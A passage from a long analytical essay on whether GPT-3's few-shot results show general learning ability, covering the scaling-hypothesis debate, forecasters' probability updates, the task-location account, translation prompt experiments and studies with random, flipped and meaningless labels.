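The argument also claims that the ability to adapt came with scale. That ability did not begin with GPT-3, since putting examples in the prompt had already helped GPT-2 with translation. Gwern saw a qualitative leap between the two models, but nostalgebraist, who had also spent a great deal of time with GPT-2, did not. In the discussion that followed his post, nostalgebraist said that GPT-2's characteristic failures had persisted across all four of its released sizes, and that the smallest and largest differed less than he had expected. GPT-2 felt familiar to him by then,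 and he had not yet seen evidence that GPT-3 was qualitatively different.

If this premise holds, AGI may need fewer new ideas than people thought. The pseudonymous writer orthonormal drew that conclusion in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2020. Orthonormal had believed that AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might be one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. After GPT-3, it seemed possible that refinement and more computing power would be enough. Gwern calls the general view the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales well, they can just train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which scale matters but researchers still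 have to invent the components of a mind one by one. He thought this would take another decade or two if all went well.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

*Why GPT-3 Matters*, a summary of the GPT-3 paper, gives the usual reason for expecting larger models to do better, which is that performance was still rising smoothly at 175 billion parameters. The continued improvement surprised Gwern. Results from other large models had led him to think that improvement was starting to slow, and that by about 100 billion parameters further growth would be hard to justify.

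Skill at predicting text rose most smoothly, though. In the discussion of his post, nostalgebraist went through the graphs for individual tasks and found that few-shot scores rose much less regularly. He thought many of them, including those for Word in Context, ANLI and most of the reading tests, had flattened out well below the level of fine-tuned models. Several others were too noisy to interpret. The trend looked encouraging on a few question-answering tests, much of the translation, and artificial tasks such as unscrambling words.

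A reader who disagreed listed eight tasks on which scores had stayed low and then begun to climb. Arithmetic scores were mostly flat up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose quickly. Scores on the hardest round of ANLI, which nostalgebraist had counted among the flat tasks, jumped at 175 billion. The reader asked how anyone could tell whether flat scores meant that the model's design was unsuited to the task or that the model wasn't yet large enough. Nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and decided that the supposed jumps were noise.

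Neither side could settle the argument with the evidence they had, because a single training run per model size can produce a jump or hide one. The reader's question was a good one, but even if a flat line is compatible with a later jump, it isn't evidence that one is coming.

Marcus and Davis were more pessimistic. They said that GPT-2 had suffered from "exactly the same weaknesses" and that a hundred times more input data had helped only a bit. In fact, the number of parameters had grown a hundredfold, while the amount of text had grown about elevenfold, going by their figure of 450 gigabytes for GPT-3. Since they tested GPT-3 by looking for familiar kinds of failure, they could show that these still occurred but not how much rarer they had become, and a forecast requires a rate of improvement.

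"More of it" is also vague. It could mean that a larger model might handle more tasks that resemble its training text, or that it might handle tasks increasingly unlike that text. Both would raise benchmark scores, but only the second would move a model toward the kind of generality in the argument's conclusion. Gwern acknowledged that he didn't know what future models would learn as their predictions improved, and that he knew of nobody who did.

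He also explained why he had long been unconvinced that models could learn intelligence from text. A perfect predictor of human writing would have to understand a great deal, but a real model might not get anywhere near perfection. Getting close might require more text than exists, or networks too large to build. The architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 had worked at a size where he had expected trouble. This is evidence that any obstacles lay further off than he had feared, but it doesn't show that there were none.

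Even if larger models would be more capable, the argument that general AI would arrive sooner also depended on someone paying to train them. Gwern, the argument's best-known advocate, thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps 10 to 100 million dollars to train, which is little by the standards of governments or large companies, but he doubted that many organisations would try. As of 26 October 2020, about five months after the paper, no other dense model had come near GPT-3 in size, and he blamed a lack of conviction more than a lack of money.

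### From adaptation to general intelligence

Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 "suggests a potential mindless path" to AGI. In his view, its training consists only of analysing the statistics of language, but doing this really well requires some of the capacities that make up general intelligence, and he saw glimmers of them in GPT-3. He expected language models to have fundamental limits, particularly in perception and action, but thought that connecting them to other mechanisms might overcome these limits.

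Others also saw GPT-3 as one component among several. Gwern called it "Not the whole picture, but a big part". "How I'm thinking about GPT-N" reports a suggestion by Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, that a large enough model could provide knowledge of the world to an otherwise simple agent that learns from rewards, and that the agent could then quickly learn to do dangerous things. On this view, whether GPT-3 itself is intelligent matters less than whether the remaining parts are easy to build, and the few-shot results are not evidence either way about how easy they are.

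Nostalgebraist rejected even the idea that few-shot prompting could be a component of AGI. He thought that language models had a real if noisy understanding of language, that GPT-2 had already displayed it, and that fine-tuning was a much better way to access it. Few-shot scores on most tasks showed no clear trend toward human level, so he argued that any AGI containing such a model would need a better way to use the model's knowledge.

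Two objections were more fundamental. Carlos Montemayor, another of the nine philosophers, argued that language serves the needs of creatures that live in an environment and care whether those needs are met. Their communication depends on shared attention, and GPT-3 was far from having anything like it. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 learns how words relate to other words and never draws conclusions about the world. They said it wrote "You are now dead" because such phrases often follow phrases like those in the story, whereas an intelligent agent would have considered whether the mixture was safe.

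Both objections deny that adapting to a prompt, even very well, brings a system much closer to general intelligence. Montemayor's is hard to test, since he was describing what genuine communication requires, and a system might do a wide range of intellectual work without communicating in his sense. Marcus and Davis made a claim about how GPT-3 works based only on its outputs. Their explanation fits the failures, but it fits less well with GPT-3's correct answer to the multiple-choice version of the same story, unless one assumes that GPT-3 was lucky or followed cues in the longer prompt.

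People often count Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the sceptics of 2020 because he wrote on Twitter that "the hype is way too much" (Synced, 2020). Zimmermann, introducing the philosophers' essays, took him to be rejecting claims that GPT-3 was close to AGI. He may have been, but he was hardly playing down where the technology was going, since he also called GPT-3 "a very early glimpse", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. Someone can think that people are exaggerating what GPT-3 can do and still accept every premise of the argument.

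The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander introduced the debate to a wide audience in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020) on Slate Star Codex. He wrote that he broadly trusted both Gwern and nostalgebraist on AI, but that they disagreed strongly about what GPT-3 implied and he didn't know enough to resolve the disagreement.

### How far forecasts moved

Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Creating an encyclopedia from GPT-3* that meta-learning or few-shot learning seemed to fascinate people more than anything else about GPT-3. But people who came to expect AGI sooner also had other reasons, and they rarely said how much each one mattered.

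GPT-3's writing made general AI seem closer to many users. *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*, a post from July 2020, describes getting songs, essays, guitar tabs and technical manuals from the model and feeling that "full AGI might not be too far away". The post does not base this on few-shot scores, and about two thirds of its samples were the best of several attempts. By early August, a machine-learning engineer had collected a list of applications that, according to Synced, included an all-purpose Excel function and a recipe creator.

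Gwern gave more reasons than anyone else. Besides meta-learning, he cited the steady fall in prediction error as models grew, old forecasts based on the computing power of brains, the low cost of GPT-3 and the crudeness of its design. He also thought that the experts who expected slow progress had been wrong for a decade without explaining why, so their forecasts that general AI was far off deserved little trust. He admitted that the standard benchmark scores would not lead anyone to expect the creative output he had seen. He wrote that the meta-learning results might, "but only if you already thought meta-learning was ...".

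None of these writers gave probabilities for their views before and after GPT-3. Chalmers wrote that human-level AGI was "still probably decades away, but the timelines are shortening", but didn't say what he had believed earlier. Gwern gave no date and ended his summary by asking whether the 2020s would bring a levelling off or a singularity. Orthonormal reported moving to earlier dates.

Two people who took part in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post did give figures. They can be compared by how strong the evidence must have seemed to each of them. By Bayes' rule,

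odds after = odds before × P(results if the claim is true) / P(results if it is false)

where the odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. The last factor measures the strength of the evidence, and one can work it out from the probabilities before and after. The first two rows of the table come from one person and the last from the other.

| Claim | Before GPT-3 | After GPT-3 | Implied factor |
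|---|---|---|---|
| Language models can be scaled up successfully | 60% | 90% | 6 |
| Transformative AI is less than five years away | 20% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Scaling current techniques will lead to superintelligence | under 30% | over 60% | over 3.5 |

The person behind the first two rows had half expected some hidden limit to stop larger models from improving, and GPT-3 removed most of that worry. This changed their view of scaling in general, and it would have done so about as much if the paper had reported only zero-shot scores. The results were strong evidence that scaling works but weak evidence that transformative AI was near, because that conclusion also depends on many other things being true.

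The other revision does rest on few-shot learning. This person had tried and failed to get GPT-2 to do arithmetic, and was struck by how much GPT-3's arithmetic improved when the prompt contained solved sums. They reasoned that since the parameters hadn't changed, GPT-3 must have picked up the pattern from the prompt, and so had a general ability to detect patterns. They predicted that a model 10 to 100 times larger would almost certainly use calculus and trigonometry in a human-like way, given a few examples.

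The few-shot results are weaker evidence that general AI will arrive sooner if a model that only locates tasks it has already learned would have scored as well. Suppose someone gives results like GPT-3's a 70% chance if scaling will lead to superintelligence and a 20% chance if it won't. The results are then 3.5 times as likely if it will, so they raise a 30% probability that scaling will lead to superintelligence to 60%. If this person learns that task location alone would often produce the same scores, and raises the 20% to 60%, the ratio drops to about 1.2 and the 30% rises only to 33%. The optimists and nostalgebraist disagreed in large part about how likely such results were if scaling wouldn't lead to superintelligence.

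Two comments from a single discussion don't show how common such revisions were, and people who changed their minds are more likely to post about it than people who didn't. Larger collections of forecasts don't show this either. In August 2020, participants in a LessWrong thread drew probability curves for the arrival of human-level AI, but those curves don't show what they had believed before GPT-3. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, records changes in the pooled estimate over time, but not the reasons for them. The paper, the first public access to the model and many demonstrations all arrived within about three months, so even if forecasters' expected date for AGI had clearly moved earlier that summer, the change couldn't be attributed to few-shot learning.

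## Task location: examples as a way of saying which task is meant

According to the task-location reading of GPT-3, the model had already learned the skills in pretraining, and the examples mainly indicated which one to use. In the earlier formula, score = r × c, r is the chance that the model attempts the intended task and c is its accuracy when it does. On this reading, examples raise r and leave c roughly unchanged.

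Translation is the clearest case of examples showing GPT-3 which task is meant. Examples raised its translation scores a great deal, but as nost wrote of GPT-3, "either it speaks French at the outset, or it doesn't", and a few dozen sentence pairs won't change that.

### Translation without examples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the main function of few-shot examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". If so, a well-worded prompt with no examples should also locate the task. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two models from OpenAI's online API. OpenAI hadn't said how large the models were, but Reynolds and McDonell took them to be the versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

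Their simplest prompt only labels the languages, with a line such as `French: Ma sœur habite à Lyon.` followed by the line `English:`. A second prompt presents the French phrase and continues, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". For comparison, they reran the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, but used 10 examples because the API couldn't take 64.

The scores are in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. BLEU counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the model's output also occur in a human translation of the same text, and it penalises output that is too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but even very good translations score well below 100 because most sentences have many acceptable translations.

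| Prompt | Examples | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as OpenAI reported | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon prompt | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while the rerun of OpenAI's format scored 27.9 with ten. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points, since the labels had already made the task clear.

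A single sentence pair raised the larger model's score from 18.7 to 24.1 in OpenAI's format but lowered it from 33.3 to 27.6 in the colon format. If the model were learning to translate from the pair, its score should have risen in both. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so content from the example appeared in the next translation. The model is much less likely to mistake ten unrelated pairs for a story.

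Reynolds and McDonell write in their abstract that zero-shot prompts "can significantly outperform few-shot prompts", which is true of the ten-example rerun but not of the best few-shot result. OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples, and nothing they tried came within four points of that. But the comparison isn't fair, because on the larger model their reruns of OpenAI's format scored below OpenAI's own figures, by 3.7 points with no examples and 7.3 with one. The API may have changed, or OpenAI may have used settings it didn't publish. The gap between their best result and 38.3 could have the same cause, or 64 examples could really help more than 10.

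The result was also weaker on the smaller model, where the colon prompt scored lower than ten examples in OpenAI's format and only the masterful translator prompt scored higher. Reynolds and McDonell had the time and money to measure only one task, and they didn't test the 175-billion-parameter model. Their evidence about translation is strong. They write that simple changes of format also improved most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, especially for question answering, but they give no scores, so the evidence about other tasks is only suggestive.

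These results also bear on the argument from model size. In OpenAI's own figures for this task, going from no examples to 64 raised the smaller model's score by 20.9 points and the larger model's by 15.9, so the larger model benefited less from examples. But the score with the colon prompt, which uses just two labels, was almost ten points higher for the larger model.

### Failing to attempt the task

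A model can get a low average BLEU score by translating every sentence badly, or by translating some well and not attempting the others. In the blog post "Language models are 0-shot interpreters", which extends Reynolds and McDonell's results, the pseudonymous writer janus noticed that when a zero-shot prompt failed, it often failed completely. The model would produce a blank line, repeat the French sentence or write another French sentence, and BLEU scores such output near zero.

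The larger model's scores show how much this could matter. Suppose it translated equally well under both zero-shot prompts whenever it translated at all, and scored zero otherwise. Scoring 18.7 with OpenAI's wording instead of 33.3 would then mean it attempted about 56% of the sentences. (This is rough, since BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores.) janus tested the idea directly by separating attempted translations from complete failures. The results seemed to confirm that the poor zero-shot prompt mainly made the model less likely to attempt a translation.

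On this evidence, nost concluded that examples help with French by "informing an already competent translator that you are requesting a translation". janus suspected that this holds for most of the translation results in the GPT-3 paper, but said that much more extensive testing would be needed to know.

janus also compared models of different sizes, adding a control prompt that gave no information about the task. This makes it possible to divide a model's few-shot score into what it gains from the instruction and what it gains from the examples on top of that. Larger models got a larger share of their few-shot performance from the instruction and a smaller share from the examples. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that examples add more points in larger models, because a smaller share of a much higher score can still be more points. But it makes that finding a strange choice of evidence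 for a new ability to learn. Nost compared it to praising a friend's sharp hearing on the grounds that, when she misses something the first time, she always catches it when you repeat it.

### Task location as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed a mathematical form of the idea that examples select a task. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way.

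Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that works out early on that it is reading a biography will predict the rest better, so pretraining rewards inferring what kind of document a passage comes from. They call this hidden kind a concept. Suppose a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The lines most likely come from biographies, where a nationality comes next, so GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability without having to be trained to learn from examples.

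In symbols, with "task" for the concept,

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

P(task) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in the training text. P(prompt | task) is the likelihood, or how probable the prompt would be if it came from text of that kind. The model then predicts an answer by averaging over tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt)

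As the examples accumulate, one task takes nearly all the weight, and the average comes down to what that task would predict.

However, a prompt jumps between examples in ways that ordinary text doesn't. Biographies rarely go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so these jumps are improbable under every concept and could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries enough information to outweigh the confusion these jumps cause. They measure this information by KL divergence, which reflects how easily one can tell text produced under one concept from text produced under another. Longer examples carry more information, and both the inputs and the answers contribute to it, which matters for later experiments that put wrong answers in the prompt.

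The model doesn't need to carry out this calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes in-context learning as "amortized" inference. The work of finding a good rule is done once, during pretraining, and the network then applies an approximation of that rule to each prompt. This makes the model efficient on familiar kinds of task, but it also builds in whatever assumptions were in the mix of training text.

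Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text, where they controlled which tasks appeared in pretraining. They defined five concepts, each with its own rules for which token tends to follow which, and generated 1,000 documents containing about 10 million tokens. Small transformers trained on these documents became more accurate as the prompt grew from 0 to 64 examples. More examples didn't help when the researchers trained a model on a single concept, so that there was nothing to identify, or when they tested a model on five concepts that weren't in its training data.

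These small models behaved like GPT-3 in several ways. In some settings, accuracy fell with the first examples and recovered with more, as GPT-3's had on LAMBADA. Accuracy also rose with model size. With 64 examples and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. So accuracy can rise with both the number of examples and model size even when there are only five tasks to choose from. However, Xie and colleagues tested the unseen concepts only on the 4-layer model, so we don't know whether the larger ones would also have failed on them.

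Their data hardly support their further conclusion that size helps in-context learning beyond making a model better at prediction. They based it on the 16-layer model doing better with examples than the 12-layer model, though the two predicted text equally well. But the margins of error on those two accuracies overlap, and the difference vanished with a vocabulary of 150 tokens. In that setting, an LSTM (an older type of network) with 28 million parameters beat all three transformers, so size was clearly not the only way to get better at using examples.

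### How much each example is worth

A small calculation shows how location alone can produce a learning curve. Suppose that a model gives the intended task a prior probability of 5%, that each example is ten times as likely under this task as under the alternatives, and that the model is right 80% of the time once it has identified the task and never otherwise. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each example multiplies them by 10, so after K examples

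expected accuracy = 0.8 × 10ᴷ / (10ᴷ + 19)

The first column of results in the table uses this formula. The next column replaces 10 with 100 to represent a model that is better at telling which kind of text an example belongs to. The last column returns to 10 but adds a clear instruction that is 200 times as likely under the right task as under a wrong one.

| K | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 10, clear instruction |
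|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 73% |
| 1 | 28% | 67% | 79% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 79% | 80% | 80% |

In the first column, accuracy rises from 4% to 79% over three examples, although the model learned nothing about how to do the task. The better model has the steeper curve, the pattern Brown and colleagues described as larger models being more proficient at in-context learning. With the clear instruction, the curve starts near its maximum and stays nearly flat, as Reynolds and McDonell found with the colon prompt on the larger model.

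The ratio also depends on which examples the user picks. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Each city is both its country's capital and its largest city, so the answer could be Washington or New York. An example that fits both tasks equally well has a ratio of 1, and even a hundred such examples would not favor either task. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul shows that the task is to name the largest city, because neither city is a capital.

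Tong and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that the influence of a prompt's wording shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, unless different examples come with different wrong instructions. The translation scores loosely fit this result. On the larger model, the gap between the colon prompt and OpenAI's wording was 14.6 points with no examples and 5.5 with ten, but it was even smaller with one.

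The simplest version of the calculation fits GPT-3's symbol-removal scores badly. The model scored 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. If its accuracy on recognised items was always about 67%, the first two scores imply a ratio of about 15, and the formula then gives 65% after just two examples. The published curve keeps rising well beyond two examples. The account could still hold if the first example rules out most of the alternatives and later ones slowly eliminate the few that are harder to exclude, but the model may instead have been getting better at removing symbols.

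Such repairs are too easy, because the same formula can fit almost any rising curve if the values are chosen to suit it. With a ratio of 1.05 instead of 10, it takes a hundred examples to reach 70%. A few-shot curve therefore can't refute the location account or do much to confirm it. Better evidence comes from changing something other than the number of examples, as Reynolds and McDonell did with the wording of the prompt and Xie and colleagues did with the training text.

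Language models also may not follow Bayes' rule at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a study which found that they violate the martingale property. This property means that someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because if they could foresee the change, they would already have made it. So if a model continues a series of examples with its own guesses, its predictions shouldn't drift one way on average. The study found that they did, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is stronger evidence against the exact formula than against task location. A model could give some examples too much weight and ignore others, and still be using the prompt to pick out a task it already knew.

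### Tasks that were not in the training text

Under Bayes' rule, if the prior probability of a task is zero, no number of examples can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Xie and colleagues assume that the task in the prompt is among those in pretraining, so their small transformer's failure on new concepts is what one would expect from the theory. Taken strictly, the account implies that GPT-3 could never do a new task from examples. Whether that is a serious restriction depends on what counts as a new task.

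Suppose that a model has a thousand simple skills, such as translating into French, picking out the nouns or putting words in capitals, and that it can apply any three of them in order. That makes a billion tasks, most of which no one has ever written down. If the model can perform any of them when prompted, then locating the right one looks much more like a general ability than like looking up an entry in a list. Locating it needn't take many examples. If the right task has a prior probability of one in a billion and each example multiplies its odds by 10, nine examples bring it to even odds and a tenth brings it to about 90%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

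The best reply to those who think task location weakens the few-shot results as evidence of general ability is that, at that scale, choosing a task involves the same arithmetic as working out a rule from examples, since both eliminate candidates. A general learner differs from a system that has only memorized many tasks because it can generate new candidates by combination, rather than relying on candidates stored one by one. The colon prompt doesn't test for this ability, because GPT-3 had surely already met the task of translating from French.

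Reynolds and McDonell themselves credited GPT-3 with a general ability. They thought that examples work because ordinary text often repeats a pattern with different contents, and that GPT-3, unlike earlier models, had learned to continue such patterns so well that it could do so even from a list with no other context. They also accepted that examples are sometimes the best way to specify a task, for instance when it needs an unusual format that is hard to describe.

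A later translation result makes it less clear what counts as a task the model has already learned. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023), a model trained only on text in each language, without matching translations, needed just five sentence pairs in its prompt to beat the best system from a 2021 competition in translating English news into Chinese. Its knowledge of the two languages must have come from pretraining, but nobody had trained it to translate. Either the text contained enough stray translations for it to learn the task anyway, or the examples led it to connect two languages it had mostly learned separately.

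Several theoretical papers from 2026 consider tasks that are unfamiliar from pretraining. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) accept that a model can't directly select a task with a prior of zero. It may still complete the task in stages if someone breaks it down into steps that are each familiar from pretraining, such as extracting a field from a record, converting it and checking the result. Errors accumulate across the steps, so one unfamiliar step can make the whole task fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 60% of the time. Tong and colleagues assume that the breakdown is already available and don't address how a model would find it, which would arguably require most of the intelligence.

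They also consider familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model that has read a lot of code associates the word with undoing a change. Their theory implies that enough good examples can outweigh one misleading instruction, because the instruction's effect stays fixed while the evidence from the examples grows as more are added. This result describes an idealised predictor, and it applies to a real model only if the model stays close to that ideal on prompts unlike its training text.

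*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) draws on work suggesting that a model may appear to succeed at a new task when the task fits structures it encountered in pretraining, and that errors can become substantial when the task doesn't fit. This is plausible, but how much it limits the model depends on how broad these structures are. The model is choosing from a list if they are narrow, but having to fit them is hardly a limitation if they are as broad as "any consistent rule for changing one string into another".

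Experiments with artificial tasks suggest that the answer depends on the training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, separates "retrieval-based" in-context learning, where the model handles new data from a task it trained on, from "true" in-context learning, where the task itself is new. Researchers can tell the two apart in artificial settings because they know which tasks the model has trained on. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, one group found that transformers could behave like the ideal Bayesian predictor even on classes of mathematical function that were missing from pretraining. Xie and colleagues' small model did less well on concepts that were new to it.

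Variety in the training tasks may explain some of the difference. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) trained transformers on artificial documents about a controlled number of topics. The models first developed a solution that relied on the context, which later gave way to one specialised to the training topics. The first solution lasted longer when the topics were more varied. Training on only five concepts puts little pressure on a network to develop more than a way of telling them apart. Web text is far more varied, so Xie and colleagues' negative result is weak evidence that GPT-3 could only choose among tasks it had stored. Success on one family of simple tasks in an artificial setting doesn't establish that GPT-3 could do more, either.

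Even a model that only locates tasks might be valuable for the range of tasks it can handle. In the discussion of *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, nostalgebraist granted that few-shot prompting could be useful as a generic tool, since it can presumably handle many tasks that no benchmark covers. He wasn't much impressed, because in his own work a few days of preparing labelled data for the exact problem gave better results than anything he could do without it, and finding a good prompt also took time. This is a fair objection to few-shot prompting as a way to get the best performance on one known problem. It is a weaker objection to the claim about generality, which concerns how many different problems a single model can take on without data prepared for any of them.

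## Experiments that change the labels in the examples

One way to test the task-location reading is to keep the examples in the prompt but give them wrong answers. A list of film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" is still recognizably about sentiment when the labels are wrong. If a model uses the examples only to identify the task, the wrong answers should barely reduce its accuracy, but if it works out what to do from the answers, it should follow them even when they are wrong.

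The table shows an invented prompt with four sets of labels. The last two rows give the predicted answer for a new review, "I laughed all the way through."

| Review | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| I left after an hour. | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| The songs are wonderful. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
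| Dull from start to finish. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| New review, if examples only locate the task | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| New review, if the model learns from the labels | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

The examples in the GPT-3 paper had correct labels, so its scores can't separate the two views. In the random and flipped versions, experimenters usually score the answers against the true sentiment. A model that only locates the task then keeps its normal accuracy, while one that learns perfectly from the examples drops to 50% with random labels and to 0% with flipped ones. A very low score on the flipped version is therefore a sign of learning.

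### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 examples per prompt and replaced each label with one chosen at random from the task's possible labels. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The 26 datasets included hate speech detection, paraphrase detection and multiple-choice questions, though GPT-3 and one other model were tested on only six of them. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still scored much higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

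Making every label wrong often lowered performance only slightly more. GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit it got from examples on multiple-choice questions. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10%, but remained better than with no examples.

Other changes to the examples affected scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when they used the models in the ordinary way. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was about as bad as giving no examples. The examples apparently helped by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers were allowed and what format to follow.

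Min and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but do learn them if learning includes adapting to the format and the range of answers. They connected this to Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location.

Random labels do much more harm to a network with no earlier knowledge of the task. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial classification task scored 78.3% normally and 49.6% with shuffled labels, which is no better than guessing. Random labels had little effect on GPT-3 because it had already learned a good deal about sentiment and hate speech.

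### Large effects behind a small average

The small average loss concealed large differences between tasks. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a South Korean team repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets. On one collection of hate speech, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. The team summarised each dataset by fitting a straight line:

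accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of correct labels

The slope β₁ averaged about 0.31, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones lowered performance by about 31 points. Across individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

Part of the disagreement comes from how experimenters get an answer out of the model. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the review. The "channel" method picks the label that makes the review most probable, and it gave a lower slope. Min and colleagues had used both methods, measured classification with a different score, F1, and averaged over tasks that some models could barely do. The Korean team found that the slope was near zero on such tasks. A model that is already guessing can't get much worse, so these tasks shrink the average drop in score without showing that models ignore labels.

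*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also gives a formula for how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

share = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with random labels and 80% with correct ones, correct labels account for 20 of the 30 points gained, a share of two thirds. In experiments, this share fell when the prompt described the task in more detail, as one would expect if the model can use either instructions or labels to identify the task.

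In the hate speech dataset, one label was much more common than the other, so making the labels wrong also changed their proportions in the prompt, which can affect a model's answers by itself. When the team used equal numbers of each label on the unbalanced datasets, the correctness of the labels still mattered, with an average slope of 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model.

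### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels can lower a model's score either because it learns from them or because they disrupt its predictions. Flipped labels are a clearer test because they follow a consistent rule that a model could learn.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, a Google team, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), tested models on prompts with flipped labels, using 16 examples per category. When they flipped all the labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. An equally able model that always followed the flipped labels would have scored 9.7%. So text-davinci-002 mostly followed the examples, even when this meant calling good reviews negative. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM models was 31%.

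The original GPT-3 did not pass this test at any size. With flipped labels, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing but not below it. The labels could stop it from reliably giving its usual answers, but couldn't get it to reliably give the opposite ones. GPT-3, which had started the argument about learning from examples, was therefore much worse than some of its successors at following examples with flipped labels.

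Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override earlier knowledge emerges as models get larger. The PaLM results support this best, because the three versions of PaLM had the same training data. OpenAI hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002, which may also have been trained differently from GPT-3 in several ways.

Another experiment replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This reduced accuracy only a little in larger models, but much more in smaller ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters, but was well above chance at 540 billion.

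Fine-tuning had mixed effects. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With meaningless labels, its smallest version beat the corresponding PaLM model by 9.6 points. But with flipped labels, no version of Flan-PaLM scored below random guessing, so all of them followed the examples less well than PaLM did. Min and colleagues had seen something similar in MetaICL, which was fine-tuned specifically to learn from examples in its prompt but lost less than one point with random labels. This makes sense if the training tasks always use labels with their normal meanings, because the model can then do well by relying on those meanings. Instruction training doesn't always have this effect, though, as text-davinci-002 shows.

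### Measuring location and learning separately

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues used random labels to measure task location, which they call task recognition, and meaningless labels to measure task learning. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of several sizes on 16 classification datasets, with up to 32 examples. For the meaningless labels, they removed the instruction and used numbers, which they reassigned for every test question so that a model couldn't rely on any association between, say, 0 and "negative".

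When the labels were random, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing after eight examples. When the labels were numbers, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large models improved with more examples. After 16 examples, the full-size GPT-3 did as well with numbers as with correct labels in words.

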